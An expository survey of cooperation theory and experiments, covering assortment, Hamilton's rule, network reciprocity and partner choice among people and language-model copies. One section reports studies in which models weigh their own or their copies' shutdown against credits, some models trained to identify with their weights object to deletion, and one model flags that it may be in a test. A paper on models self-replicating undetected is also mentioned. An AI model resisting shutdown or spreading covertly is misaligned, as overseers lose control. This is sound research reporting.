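Relatedness helps cooperators by making them meet each other more often, and other kinds of assortment can do the same. Suppose a player meets its own type with probability a and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a fraction x cooperates.

1. A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability a + (1 − a)x, so a cooperator earns b[a + (1 − a)x] − c on average.
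2. A defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − a)x, so a defector earns b(1 − a)x.
3. The cooperator's advantage is ab − c, whatever the value of x.

Cooperation therefore earns more when ab > c. With b = 2, c = 1, a = 0.6 and half the players cooperating, a cooperator meets another cooperator 80% of the time and earns 0.6 on average. A defector meets a cooperator 20% of the time and earns 0.4 on average.

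With random meetings, a is zero and cooperators always earn less. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, quotes the biologist Alan Grafen, who wrote in 1984 that "with random selection there is no selection for altruism". Bergstrom also shows that Hamilton's rule is a special case of the condition on a. If each sibling inherits its behaviour from a randomly chosen parent, a is 1/2, the same as the siblings' relatedness.

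The condition resembles evidential decision theory's (EDT) condition for cooperating with a copy. Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), traced the resemblance to Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, a founding text of EDT. Jeffrey weighted each outcome of an act by its probability given that act. A strategy's average payoff likewise depends on how often its users meet each kind of partner. Skyrms, in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (2002), derived Hamilton's rule in this way, with relatedness equal to a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one.

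Skyrms's calculation does not settle the dispute about how to play against a copy, because its probabilities are frequencies in a population, and the players don't need to know them or choose anything.

Evolution can, however, produce individuals who choose as if their partners would mirror them. Bergstrom describes the behaviour that evolves when a is constant as a "semi-Kantian" rule, under which one should act as if one believed that the partner will copy one's action with probability a and otherwise behave like a random member of the population.

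Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, reached a similar result for preferences. In their model, people choose rationally given what they want, nobody can see what anyone else wants, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. The stable preference is to maximise

(1 − κ) × (actual payoff) + κ × (payoff if the partner did the same),

where κ, the degree of morality, equals a. For two players, this is the formula behind the similarity equilibrium, with κ in place of s, so the thresholds for cooperation are the same. The stable κ depends on who meets whom and not on the payoffs. A model that acquired its preferences in some other way has no particular reason to have a κ that matches how often it meets its copies.

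### Four quantities with the same threshold

In the donation game, four different quantities favour cooperation when they are above c/b, which is 1/2 in the running example.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it helps to determine |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared interest w** | How much a player values its partner's payoff | What the player chooses |
| **Similarity s** | How likely the partner is to change its choice in the same way, from the player's viewpoint | What the player chooses, if it accepts EDT |
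| **Relatedness r** | How far one individual's genes predict its partner's, beyond the population average | Which genes spread |
| **Assortment a** | How much more often cooperators meet cooperators than defectors do | Which strategies spread |

An agent can have one of these without the others. If a buyer tells their agent to treat the seller's interests as equal to their own, w is 1, even if the seller's agent runs an unrelated model and always defects. Two exact copies with selfish instructions and no randomness in their answers have an s close to 1 but a w of 0.

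Human identical twins have an r of 1 for almost every gene. But if they fell out years ago and know different things about a deal, one twin's choice may be weak evidence of the other's. Assortment can occur without kinship or concern for others. Suppose a trading platform pairs agents from different companies by their records, so that agents with fixed cooperative policies mostly meet each other. Then a is high, although the agents share no weights and each cares only about its own payoff. If one agent defected today, its partner would still cooperate because the partner's policy is fixed.

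The four thresholds coincide because costs and benefits are additive in the donation game. Skyrms gives an example where they differ. Two players get 3 each for cooperating and 2 each for defecting, but a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If clones always meet their own type, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 2, so cooperation spreads. Suppose instead that two players value each other's payoffs as much as their own. Their total is 6 if both cooperate and 8 if only one does, so each prefers to defect against a cooperator. Skyrms uses the example to correct biologists who simply add r times a relative's payoff to an individual's own. The example also shows that instructing copies to care about each other can have a different effect from ensuring they act alike.

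### Why clones in nature cooperate

Some aphids reproduce by cloning, and in certain species some of the young become soldiers, which attack predators and never reproduce. A gene that turns some of its carriers into soldiers can spread because the soldiers' sisters carry it too, and protected clones leave more descendants than unprotected ones. Selection could favour the gene only because other clones lacked it. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* lists sterile insects, the stalk cells of slime moulds and the body cells of animals as prominent examples of altruism that this kind of theory explains.

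A model's weights have no comparable history, because developers don't usually select them for how well their copies treat one another. Training on the copies' combined reward would encourage cooperation, somewhat as selection did among aphids, but training each copy on its own score discourages it. A model may also absorb ideas about loyalty and kinship from human writing, though that writing is mostly about families and friends, and it is unclear whether a model would apply these ideas to its copies.

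Researchers can give artificial agents a history of selection. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, researchers let robots evolve. Hamilton's original rule always correctly predicted when altruism would emerge, even though the robots' genes interacted in ways that the usual theory rules out.

Cooperation has limits even among clones. In at least one aphid species, individuals that move into another clone's colony put less effort into defending it and mature faster. A more extreme case is a line of Cape honeybees in South Africa, all descended from a single worker that lived around 1990. These bees enter colonies of another subspecies, lay eggs and do very little work, and the colonies eventually collapse. The bees in this line are nearly identical, but selection favoured spreading to new colonies rather than preserving the ones they lived in.

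### When relatives are also rivals

Animals that stay close to home have relatives as neighbours, which ought to favour helping neighbours. But relatives who live together also compete for the same space. In 1992, the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that these two effects cancel out in a simple model where each group has a fixed number of breeding places, all the adults die each generation, and some of the young move away.

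1. A helper loses c offspring, and neighbours with relatedness r gain b. The gene for helping therefore gains rb − c at first.
2. The group now has b − c extra young but no extra places, so some of them displace other young from the group.
3. In Taylor's model, this competition costs the gene r(b − c).
4. The overall effect is rb − c − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r), which is negative whenever r is below 1.

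The result no longer depends on the benefit, b. With r = 1/2 and c = 1, the gene loses 1/2 whether b is 2 or 200. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* includes a term of this kind in Hamilton's rule and calls it the kin competition cost.

Local competition also helps explain why update rules matter so much on lattices. Cooperators keep some of the gain from helping their neighbours only if they also compete with players further away, as they do under death-birth updating.

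Copies with frozen weights don't compete for places, so this problem doesn't arise. It could arise if a company gave each department a fixed number of agents and regularly replaced the worst performer's prompt with the best performer's. A prompt that made an agent help its own department would then also help the prompts it was competing with.

### Invasion from within

In a genetic population, a single mutant can start a change that spreads to everyone. The table shows what happens to a mutant when b = 2, c = 1, and the population is so large that the mutant barely affects anyone else's average payoff.

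| | Random meetings (a = 0) | Strong assortment (a = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutant defectors among cooperators** | Earn 2 against the cooperators' 1, and spread | Earn 0.5 against the cooperators' 1, and die out |
| **Mutant cooperators among defectors** | Earn −1 against the defectors' 0, and die out | Earn 0.5 against the defectors' 0, and spread |

Mutants can therefore spread defection through a cooperative population or cooperation through a defecting one, depending on assortment. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* is an example of the first. When its amoebae run out of food, they gather into a stalk topped with spores, and about a fifth of them die to form the stalk. Some mutants contribute less than their share to the stalk and so produce more than their share of the spores. One such mutant makes hardly any spores on its own, so it does well only when mixed with cooperators.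 In nature most amoebae gather with close relatives, which limits the spread of such mutants.

Cancer is a closer comparison because the cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg. They begin with the same genes, like copies of a model with the same weights, but can mutate as they divide. A cell whose mutations make it divide faster leaves more descendants, even if they eventually kill the body. Animals have evolved many defences against cancer because animals without them tended to die before reproducing.

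A uniform fleet has no such mutants, because computers can copy weights exactly. Defectors therefore can't invade a cooperative fleet from within, but a fleet that always defects can start cooperating only if something outside changes it. A developer can switch every copy to cooperation or defection in a single update, far faster than any gene could spread.

Language models could become an evolving population if they reproduced with inherited variation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tests whether the offspring of small models, which researchers can easily rebuild in each generation, can inherit variation and improve under selection. It also considers whether Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model, can replicate by teaching a child model. It notes that today's large models need so much computing power and storage that it would be easy to detect them spreading secretly, though better hardware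 and algorithms may change this.

### Concern for copies or prediction of copies?

A model has no history of kin selection, but it may still help its copies because it cares about them or because it expects them to act as it does. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed an experiment to tell these reasons apart. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform where every instance paid 10 credits per round for computing and would be permanently shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between two packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance.

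Some choices measured how much the model valued the other instance's credits. The model chose between a package that gave the other instance 40 credits and itself nothing, and one that gave itself a varying number of credits and the other nothing. A model that was equally likely to choose either package when it would receive 20 credits would have a w of 1/2. Other choices offered thousands of credits to the other instance if the model let itself be shut down, or 100 credits to the model if it let the other be shut down. The researchers also let models give up tasks they preferred so that the other instance could do more of its own preferred tasks.

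The descriptions of the other instance were the most important part of the design. One condition called it the model's "own continuation", with the same weights and context, including the present choice. Another called it a "fork" of the model and kept the rest of the wording identical. A continuation and a fork are equally easy to predict, so if the model treats them differently, that suggests its choice depends on more than prediction. Other descriptions gave the instance the same weights but a different history, or different weights. Some descriptions with different weights also gave the instance similar goals or capabilities, and one said it spent its spare resources on video games.

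GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued credits for other instances less. It often let itself be shut down so that its continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for anyone else, including its fork. It was quite willing to let its continuation be shut down for 100 credits, as if only the total for the two of them mattered. Sharing weights was therefore not enough to make Sol treat another instance as itself, and the effect of sharing context depended on whether the other instance was called a "continuation" or a "fork".

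**GLM 5.3** behaved much like Sol, but it gave some weight to keeping every kind of partner running. That hardly changed when the researchers said that future partners would see its choices, so it doesn't seem to have been an attempt to win future favours. Both GLM and Sol became more generous with credits and tasks when their choices were public, which suggests that they also had strategic reasons to cooperate.

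Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly everyone well. It valued other instances' credits as highly as its own, let itself be shut down to keep them running, and usually took work it liked less to benefit them. The main exception was the model that played video games, whose shutdown Fable was more willing to allow. Making its choices public had little effect. Fable's behaviour towards its copies therefore mostly reflected a general concern for others.

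Perrault and Wilder also tested whether the models reasoned from similarity. They told the models that the game was a training evaluation, that many models with the same or different weights would play it many times, and that each model's reward would be its average number of credits. If copies make the same choices, a policy of helping copies should raise that average. Sol and GLM instead became much more selfish. Only Fable favoured its continuation and fork over other instances when credits were at stake. It also became more willing to let copies be shut down for credits, which makes sense if it was trying to maximise the total credits across copies.

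These results suggest that concern explains more of the models' generosity than prediction does. They may not apply to a prisoner's dilemma, because the other instance didn't make a choice that could help or harm the model. Perrault and Wilder also warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter what current models do. The setting was plainly artificial, and in 19% of its ordinary responses GLM mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. In one condition Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 times, so the estimate for that condition is based on only five responses.

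Developers may be able to change how a model regards its copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that, without special training, models described an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of responses. Researchers then trained some versions of the models to identify with their weights and others to identify with a single running instance. The first group called the other deployment themselves 70% of the time, while the second never did. The first group also objected to the deletion of their weights, but approved of it when the same weights would continue to run elsewhere.

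## Experiments with people and language models on networks

The theory of lattices and hubs mostly assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more. Several experiments have tested whether people on a network do this. Researchers have since repeated two of these experiments with copies of language models.

### People on a lattice and on a network with hubs

For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 students on a lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network with hubs, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Each round, a student chose once whether to cooperate or defect with all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone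 who met a defector earned 0.

As in Nowak and May's model, a player who meets a defector gets nothing whether they cooperate (S = 0) or defect (P = 0), so the game is only a weak prisoner's dilemma. Many of the simulations in which hubs help cooperators also use these payoffs, and their results implied that cooperation should be high in this game, especially on the network with hubs.

Cooperation fell almost identically on both networks, quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then more slowly to about 30%. Some students almost always cooperated and others almost never did, in similar proportions on both networks. Students with many neighbours did not clearly behave differently from those with few, although there were too few hubs to be sure.

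The students don't seem to have copied neighbours who earned more. They could see what each neighbour had chosen and earned, but only their neighbours' choices and their own last move predicted what they did next, not the differences in earnings. Having many cooperative neighbours made students more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated themselves, but not if they had just defected. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had built this pattern into their earlier simulations, which correctly predicted that the network would make no difference.

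The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically copy the best-paid neighbour. It is a weaker test of whether hubs would help cooperation among people who did, because the screen showed neighbours' earnings rescaled to the student's own number of links. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, so it earns 70. One of its neighbours is a defector with two links, to the hub and to another defector, and earns 10. This defector would see the hub's earnings as 70 × 2/16 = 8.75, less than its own. Szolnoki and colleagues found that hubs lose most of their advantage when players compare averages instead of totals, so hubs might have had little effect here even if students had always copied whoever appeared to earn most.

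### When a fixed ring helped people

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that most earlier experiments had offered too small a benefit for the number of neighbours. For example, one used b/c = 3 on a lattice with four neighbours, although the rule from weak selection requires b/c to be greater than the number of neighbours, k. Some also did not show players what their neighbours earned, so they could not copy the successful ones.

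To test the rule, researchers placed people on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three players on either side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when the researchers reshuffled everyone's position after each round.

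In the second experiment, 1,163 people played online for 15 rounds. Only three of the nine combinations of b/c and k satisfied the rule. In these three, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, while in the other six it kept falling. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of b/c, so larger benefits alone don't explain it. Cooperation again declined when the researchers reshuffled the players, even when b/c was greater than k.

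Where the rule held, cooperators soon had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did. This assortment stopped defectors from earning significantly more than cooperators. With b/c = 2, as in the running example, cooperation kept falling even when each player had only two neighbours.

The Spanish experiment is an awkward case for the rule. For prisoner's dilemmas in general, the quantity that has to be greater than k is

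(T + R − S − P) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. With the Spanish payoffs it is 17/3, or about 5.7, well above the four neighbours on the lattice. Rand and colleagues point out that the Spanish researchers ran each network only once. They also suggest that teenagers may try out moves more often than adults. A cooperator in the middle of a cluster who defects just to see what happens can break the cluster up, so the more people experiment, the larger the benefit has to be. In the conditions that satisfied the rule, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time. In theory, this raises the threshold for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99. In the other conditions they switched 14.1% of the time.

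In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people in 15 groups on fixed lattices and 10 groups with changing neighbours. They concluded that the way these people updated their choices does not promote cooperation on networks.

### Did the players on the ring imitate each other?

The rule b/c > k comes from a model of players who copy successful neighbours, but people can follow the rule without copying anyone. As Rand and colleagues note, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive only when b/c exceeds k. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it would therefore have the same threshold. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), simulated players who learned from rewards also reproduced part of the result. With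 k = 2 and b/c = 6, they cooperated more when their neighbours were fixed than when their neighbours were reshuffled. This difference disappeared with b/c = 2.

Identical copies in a fleet could all run such a rule. Suppose the copies form a long ring, so that each has two neighbours, and half of them, chosen at random, cooperate in the first round. Each copy keeps cooperating as long as cooperating earned it a positive payoff in the last round, and otherwise defects from then on.

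| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed ring, b/c = 6** | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| **Reshuffled ring, b/c = 6** | 50% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 9.3% |
| **Fixed ring, b/c = 2** | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |

With b/c = 6, one cooperating neighbour is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. On the fixed ring, cooperators without such a neighbour stop cooperating after the first round, and the rest keep cooperating indefinitely. Reshuffling keeps separating cooperators from each other, so more of them stop every round. With b/c = 2, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours, so the copies at both ends of each row of cooperators stop cooperating every round until none are left.

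The pattern resembles the one Rand and colleagues found, but no copy ever adopts another's strategy. The clusters consist of copies that made the same move, and all copies in the fleet have the same policy throughout. A fixed network can therefore protect cooperation in a uniform fleet if the policy responds to the copy's own payoffs in the right way. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* similarly concludes that, among people, networks neither support nor inhibit cooperation in general, and that their effect depends on how individuals update their strategies.

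### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ring

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ring experiments with two models that are now long out of date. Groups of 8 copies played for 50 rounds and groups of 25 for 15 rounds, with five runs of each. All the copies in a group had the same instructions, which told them to pretend to be human, so the groups were uniform fleets. The copies saw their neighbours' choices and points and could imitate successful moves, but no policy could replace another. The experiments therefore tested how a fixed policy responds to a network, and could not test whether cooperative strategies spread.

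When each player had two neighbours (k = 2) and the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 6, GPT-4 cooperated more if its neighbours changed every round than if they were fixed, the opposite of what people did. Like people, it cooperated most on the sparsest rings when the benefit was large. But since fixing its neighbours didn't make it cooperate more, GPT-4 was probably responding to the payoffs in the prompt and not to clusters of cooperators around it.

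GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the benefit or the number of neighbours. Unlike people's, its average cooperation rate also rose and fell in a two-round cycle. Han and colleagues think the agents produced this cycle on their own rather than in response to their neighbours.

Identical copies can easily produce cycles like this. Suppose every copy cooperates in the first round and then switches its move with probability 0.9 each round. The share of cooperators goes from 100% to 10%, 82%, 24% and 70%, and gradually settles at 50% as random draws put the copies out of step. People who alternated in this way would be less likely to start with the same move, so their switches would mostly cancel out. Copies can therefore all defect at once without reasoning about each other or even responding to each other.

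### Llama 4 in the Spanish experiment

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeated the Spanish experiment in 2026 with language models in place of the students. The researchers used the original networks and payoffs, and in the reshuffled condition they also used the original sequence of links.

The researchers first tested nine open-weight models on the lattice, one at a time. The models cooperated at very different rates, with Qwen3 32B cooperating the most. Versions of Llama altered to weaken their alignment training also behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, so the researchers used it for the other tests. Its resemblance to people is therefore partly due to this selection.

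Every copy of Llama 4 received the same standing instructions, apart from the number of neighbours mentioned. The instructions described it as a high-school student who wanted to earn as much as possible. The copies saw their neighbours' moves and rescaled earnings, but as in the ring experiments, there was no second policy that could spread. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

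| | Same neighbours throughout | New neighbours every round |
|---|---|---|
| **People, lattice** | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.2% (20.9) |
| **People, hubs** | 40.5% (15.8) | 32.2% (20.9) |
| **Llama 4, lattice** | 29.1% (6.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| **Llama 4, hubs** | 31.4% (14.8) | 36.1% (8.9) |

When neighbours were fixed, cooperation was higher on the network with hubs than on the lattice, by 3.7 percentage points among people and 2.3 among copies. Hubs have a far larger effect in simulations of imitation.

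People cooperated about 8 points more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. The order of play may partly explain this, since the same students played with fixed neighbours first, and cooperation with changing neighbours started at about the low level it had reached by then. Llama 4 cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones on the lattice, but less on the network with hubs. This reversal could be due to chance, because the researchers report only one run for each network with changing neighbours. They repeated the simulations with fixed neighbours 20 times and found consistent patterns.

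The largest difference between the two networks, 12.3 points, occurred among copies whose neighbours changed every round. Clusters of cooperators can't last under those conditions, so network reciprocity can't explain the difference. Each copy kept the same number of neighbours, so Llama 4's policy may depend on that number, or the difference may again be due to chance.

On the fixed lattice, cooperation rates varied much less among the copies than among the students. If every copy had cooperated with probability 0.291 in each of the 51 rounds, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 6.4 points, close to the measured 6.9. The same calculation gives 6.8 points for the students, but the measured figure was 17.0. Dispositions therefore varied among the students but little among the copies.

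On the network with hubs, however, the copies' standard deviation was more than twice as large, though they all had the same policy. Copies with different numbers of neighbours received different information, which probably led some to cooperate much more than others. So the network affected which copies cooperated but hardly changed the average.

The researchers struggled to make the copies as varied as people. Random temperatures on the lattice made little difference, and neither did backstories that specified whether the agent was a student, its gender, or both. The copies' spread came closest to the students' when the researchers replaced half of the copies with players that chose at random.

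Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to a real fleet. The researchers told the models that their neighbours were human, and note that this substantially affected how the models behaved. A copy told that it is playing people has little reason to treat its choice as evidence of what the others will do. The game was also the weak dilemma, in which a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Llama 4 might cooperate less in the running example, where cooperating with a defector earns less than defecting.

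### NetworkGames and the choice of hubs

Qiu's fifty agents had different policies because their prompts gave them different Myers-Briggs personalities. In pairs, the "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and the "thinking" types 22%. Agents couldn't change their personality or adopt a neighbour's, and their prompts didn't show their neighbours' total earnings, so cooperative personalities couldn't spread through success. The simulations therefore test whether it matters how a fixed mixture of policies is arranged on a network.

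Unlike the players in the other experiments, Qiu's agents could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. The reported cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperated, so it is lower than the share of cooperative choices. For example, if agents cooperated independently 69% of the time, both would cooperate on about 48% of links.

Qiu compared four networks over 20 rounds. Two were "small-world" networks, made by starting with a ring and moving some links to random places. The clustering coefficient measures how often two of an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other.

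| Network | Links with mutual cooperation | Same, without information on neighbours | Clustering coefficient | Average steps between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular** | 47.8% | 24.2% | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| **Small-world, 10% of links moved** | 45.6% | 24.6% | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| **Small-world, 50% of links moved** | 36.7% | 24.8% | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| **Scale-free, with hubs** | 42.0% | 23.4% | 0.26 | 2.5 |

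Qiu argues that the regular network led because its high clustering let cooperators support one another, while shortcuts expose cooperators to distant defectors. But the regular network had the lowest clustering of the four. A ring in which everyone is linked to two neighbours on each side would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5, so Qiu's regular network probably had random links rather than a lattice structure. Shortcuts don't explain the results either, because the regular network and the more heavily rewired one had almost the same average distance between agents, yet their cooperation rates differed by 11 points.

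The regular network's lead may be real for Llama 3.2, because that network also came first when Qiu repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, which changed the links and the placement of personalities, and again with 100 and 300 agents. But its rate varied from 47.8% to 64.6% between seeds, more than the four networks differed in any single comparison. Other models gave different rankings. With Gemma 3, the network with hubs did best, at 18.2% against 14.3% for the regular one. With Qwen 2.5, both were at 6.3%.

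Each agent's prompt normally included the share of its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed this information, cooperation fell to about 24% on every network (see the column without information on neighbours). The network seems to have mattered because the agents' policies responded to their neighbours' behaviour, which can happen without any competition between strategies.

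**Changing the hubs.** In another test, Qiu chose the personalities of the five best-connected agents on the scale-free network and gave the other 45 a random mixture. In one version, all five hubs were ESFJs, whose prompt described them as caring and keen on harmony. In another, they were ENTJs, whose prompt described them as confident, strategic and focused on success.

| Personality of the hubs | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
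|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative (ESFJ)** | 67.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| **Mixed** | 43.8% | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| **Selfish (ENTJ)** | 28.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% |

Cooperative hubs raised mutual cooperation each time, but by 24 points with the first seed and only 6 with the third. Selfish hubs lowered it more consistently, by 16 to 22 points.

Much of this could come directly from the hubs' own moves. Suppose half of all links involve one of the five hubs, no two hubs are linked, and every agent cooperates independently 66% of the time. Both agents then cooperate on 44% of the links, about the same as with mixed hubs in the first column. If nobody else changes, the figure rises to 55% when the hubs always cooperate and falls to 22% when they always defect.

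The rise to 67.5% is larger than this, so the other agents probably became more cooperative too. They had reason to, because they could see from their prompts both that more of their neighbours were cooperating and which personality type each opponent had. In a separate test, agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with "feeling" types than with "thinking" types.

This is a different hub effect from the one in evolutionary simulations, where a cooperating hub earns a lot and its neighbours copy it. Qiu's hubs kept their assigned personalities however much they earned. The result is still useful to someone who runs a fleet of copies, since changing the prompts of a few well-connected ones can affect a large share of interactions. The hubs' influence seems to weaken in larger networks. With 300 agents, 30 of them hubs, mutual cooperation was 61.5% with cooperative hubs, 46.2%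 with mixed ones and 38.8% with selfish ones.

Qiu also had pairs of agents play without personality prompts or information about their opponent's type. These identical agents cooperated 7.4% of the time, compared with 49% for pairs with personalities. Qiu did not test them on a network, so the simulations don't show whether any arrangement of links would have increased their cooperation.

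## Partner choice, reputation and agreements among copies

If a fixed network doesn't make copies cooperate, the people who run them can rewrite the prompts of a few hubs, as Qiu did, or let copies choose their partners. They can also change the game, for example by letting copies sign contracts.

### Choosing partners

In a 2006 model by Santos and colleagues, players could change their links as well as their strategies. Everyone wanted links to cooperators, so when a cooperator was linked to a defector, the cooperator wanted to move the link and the defector wanted to keep it. The outcome was random but slightly favoured whoever had earned more. For example, a defector with 20 more points kept the link about 52% of the time. If the cooperator won, it moved the link to a random one of the defector's other neighbours. Defectors also look for cooperators, so their neighbours are a sensible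 place to search.

The simulations had 1,000 players with an average of 30 links each. On a fixed network with that many links, the weak-selection rule requires b/c above 30. But when players changed links more than about four times as often as they changed strategies, cooperators completely replaced defectors even at b/c = 2, the value in the running example. Near this threshold, the few surviving cooperators became hubs because other players kept moving links to them.

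People responded to partner choice in a similar way. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often. It decayed when they could change them only occasionally, when the network changed at random every round, and when the network was fixed. People tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

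Avoiding defectors doesn't always help. Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks*, modelled individuals who live in separate patches and can move between them. Cooperators leave a patch after others defect against them a certain number of times in a row. If movement between patches is too slow, every patch ends up with the same mixture of cooperators and defectors. Once the rate of movement passes a sharp threshold, cooperators become the majority in some patches.

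Cooperators who leave at the first defection never create havens. Havens can form only if the number of defections it takes to make a cooperator leave, multiplied by cooperators' share of the patch, is more than 1. In the paper's main example their share is 47%, so they must wait for a third defection. If they leave sooner, an extra cooperator in a patch doesn't lead enough others to stay. But this example is a snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors can coexist in one patch. Fahimipour and colleagues proved that havens can't form in this way in a prisoner's dilemma, where a patch has no stable mixture of the two for movement to separate.

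### When every partner runs the same policy

Partner choice can bring cooperators together, and so create assortment, only if some players are more cooperative than others. Suppose half of a fleet cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 50%. A random partner then cooperates 70% of the time. A partner who has just defected probably belongs to the less cooperative half and has a 57% chance of cooperating next time, so it makes sense to switch partners. In a uniform fleet where every copy cooperates 70% of the time, a partner who has just defected is as likely to cooperate next time as any replacement. If every copy always defects, switching partners never leads to a cooperator.

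Even with two policies, sorting may do little to raise the fleet's total payoff. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, mentions the extreme case in which players change their links but never their strategies. Suppose every copy has four links, half the copies always cooperate and half always defect. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0 and defectors earn 4 when links are random. If cooperators link only to each other, they earn 4 and defectors earn 0. The average is 2 in both cases, because each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total regardless of who receives it. The total rises only if cooperators have more links than defectors.

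Changing partners can still help a uniform fleet if the policy responds to a partner's record. Suppose every copy cooperates with a new partner and then repeats that partner's last move, but by mistake does the opposite 5% of the time. In permanent pairs, one mistake starts a chain of retaliation, and in the long run the copies cooperate only half the time. If pairs split up after any defection and both copies start again with someone new, they cooperate 95% of the time. Nobody has found a better partner, since all the copies are the same, but the split has ended the feud. (A single copy that always defected would do very well here, because it would meet a new cooperator every round.)

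An experiment with people suggests that this matters in practice. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) classified 360 people as prosocial or egoistic by questionnaire and placed them in networks of twelve, some containing only one type. Participants knew nothing about a new partner's past. In all-prosocial networks, the freedom to drop partners significantly increased cooperation, and prosocial people were 75% less likely to get into cycles of retaliation when they had this freedom.

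In all-egoist networks, the increase was not statistically significant. Melamed and colleagues conclude that partner choice promotes cooperation only among prosocial people. This conclusion may be too strong, because the estimated effect among egoists was about two thirds as large, and the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

Egoists could also cooperate for fear of losing a partner. If a copy that defects then spends n rounds alone, it saves c once and loses b − c in each of those rounds. With b = 2 and c = 1, two rounds alone are enough to make defection a net loss. This threat works on identical copies too, as long as they leave defectors and understand that others will do the same. It fails if a defector can immediately find a partner who doesn't know its record. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, suggest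 that the hope of attracting new partners leads people to cooperate even when many of their current neighbours defect.

### Four ways to change the game

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four other mechanisms for making cooperation worthwhile to selfish players. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game in every combination. The prisoner's dilemma was the running example with 1 added to every payoff. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, and the models made over 50,000 decisions in total.

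**Repetition** lets players answer defection with defection. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, players can cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Mutual cooperation then earns each player b − c per round for an average of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, while defecting at once earns b and then nothing. Cooperation is therefore better when δ > c/b. *CoopEval* used δ = 0.8, so in the running example a cooperator expects 5 points in total and a defector 2.

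With reputation, players get a new partner every round but can see the partner's recent moves. If Ann defects against Bob because he cheated someone else, Carol may see only that Ann defected and punish her for it, a problem that doesn't arise with repetition. A second version of the mechanism therefore also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. A good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. In the running example, a player whose partner delegates earns 1 by delegating too and 0 by defecting independently. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating and defecting earn the same. A selfish player therefore never loses by delegating instead of defecting.

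Contracts add payments between the players. If a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5, cooperation becomes the dominant choice, earning 1 rather than 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 rather than 0 against a defector. In *CoopEval* the models wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves, then voted on which one to use.

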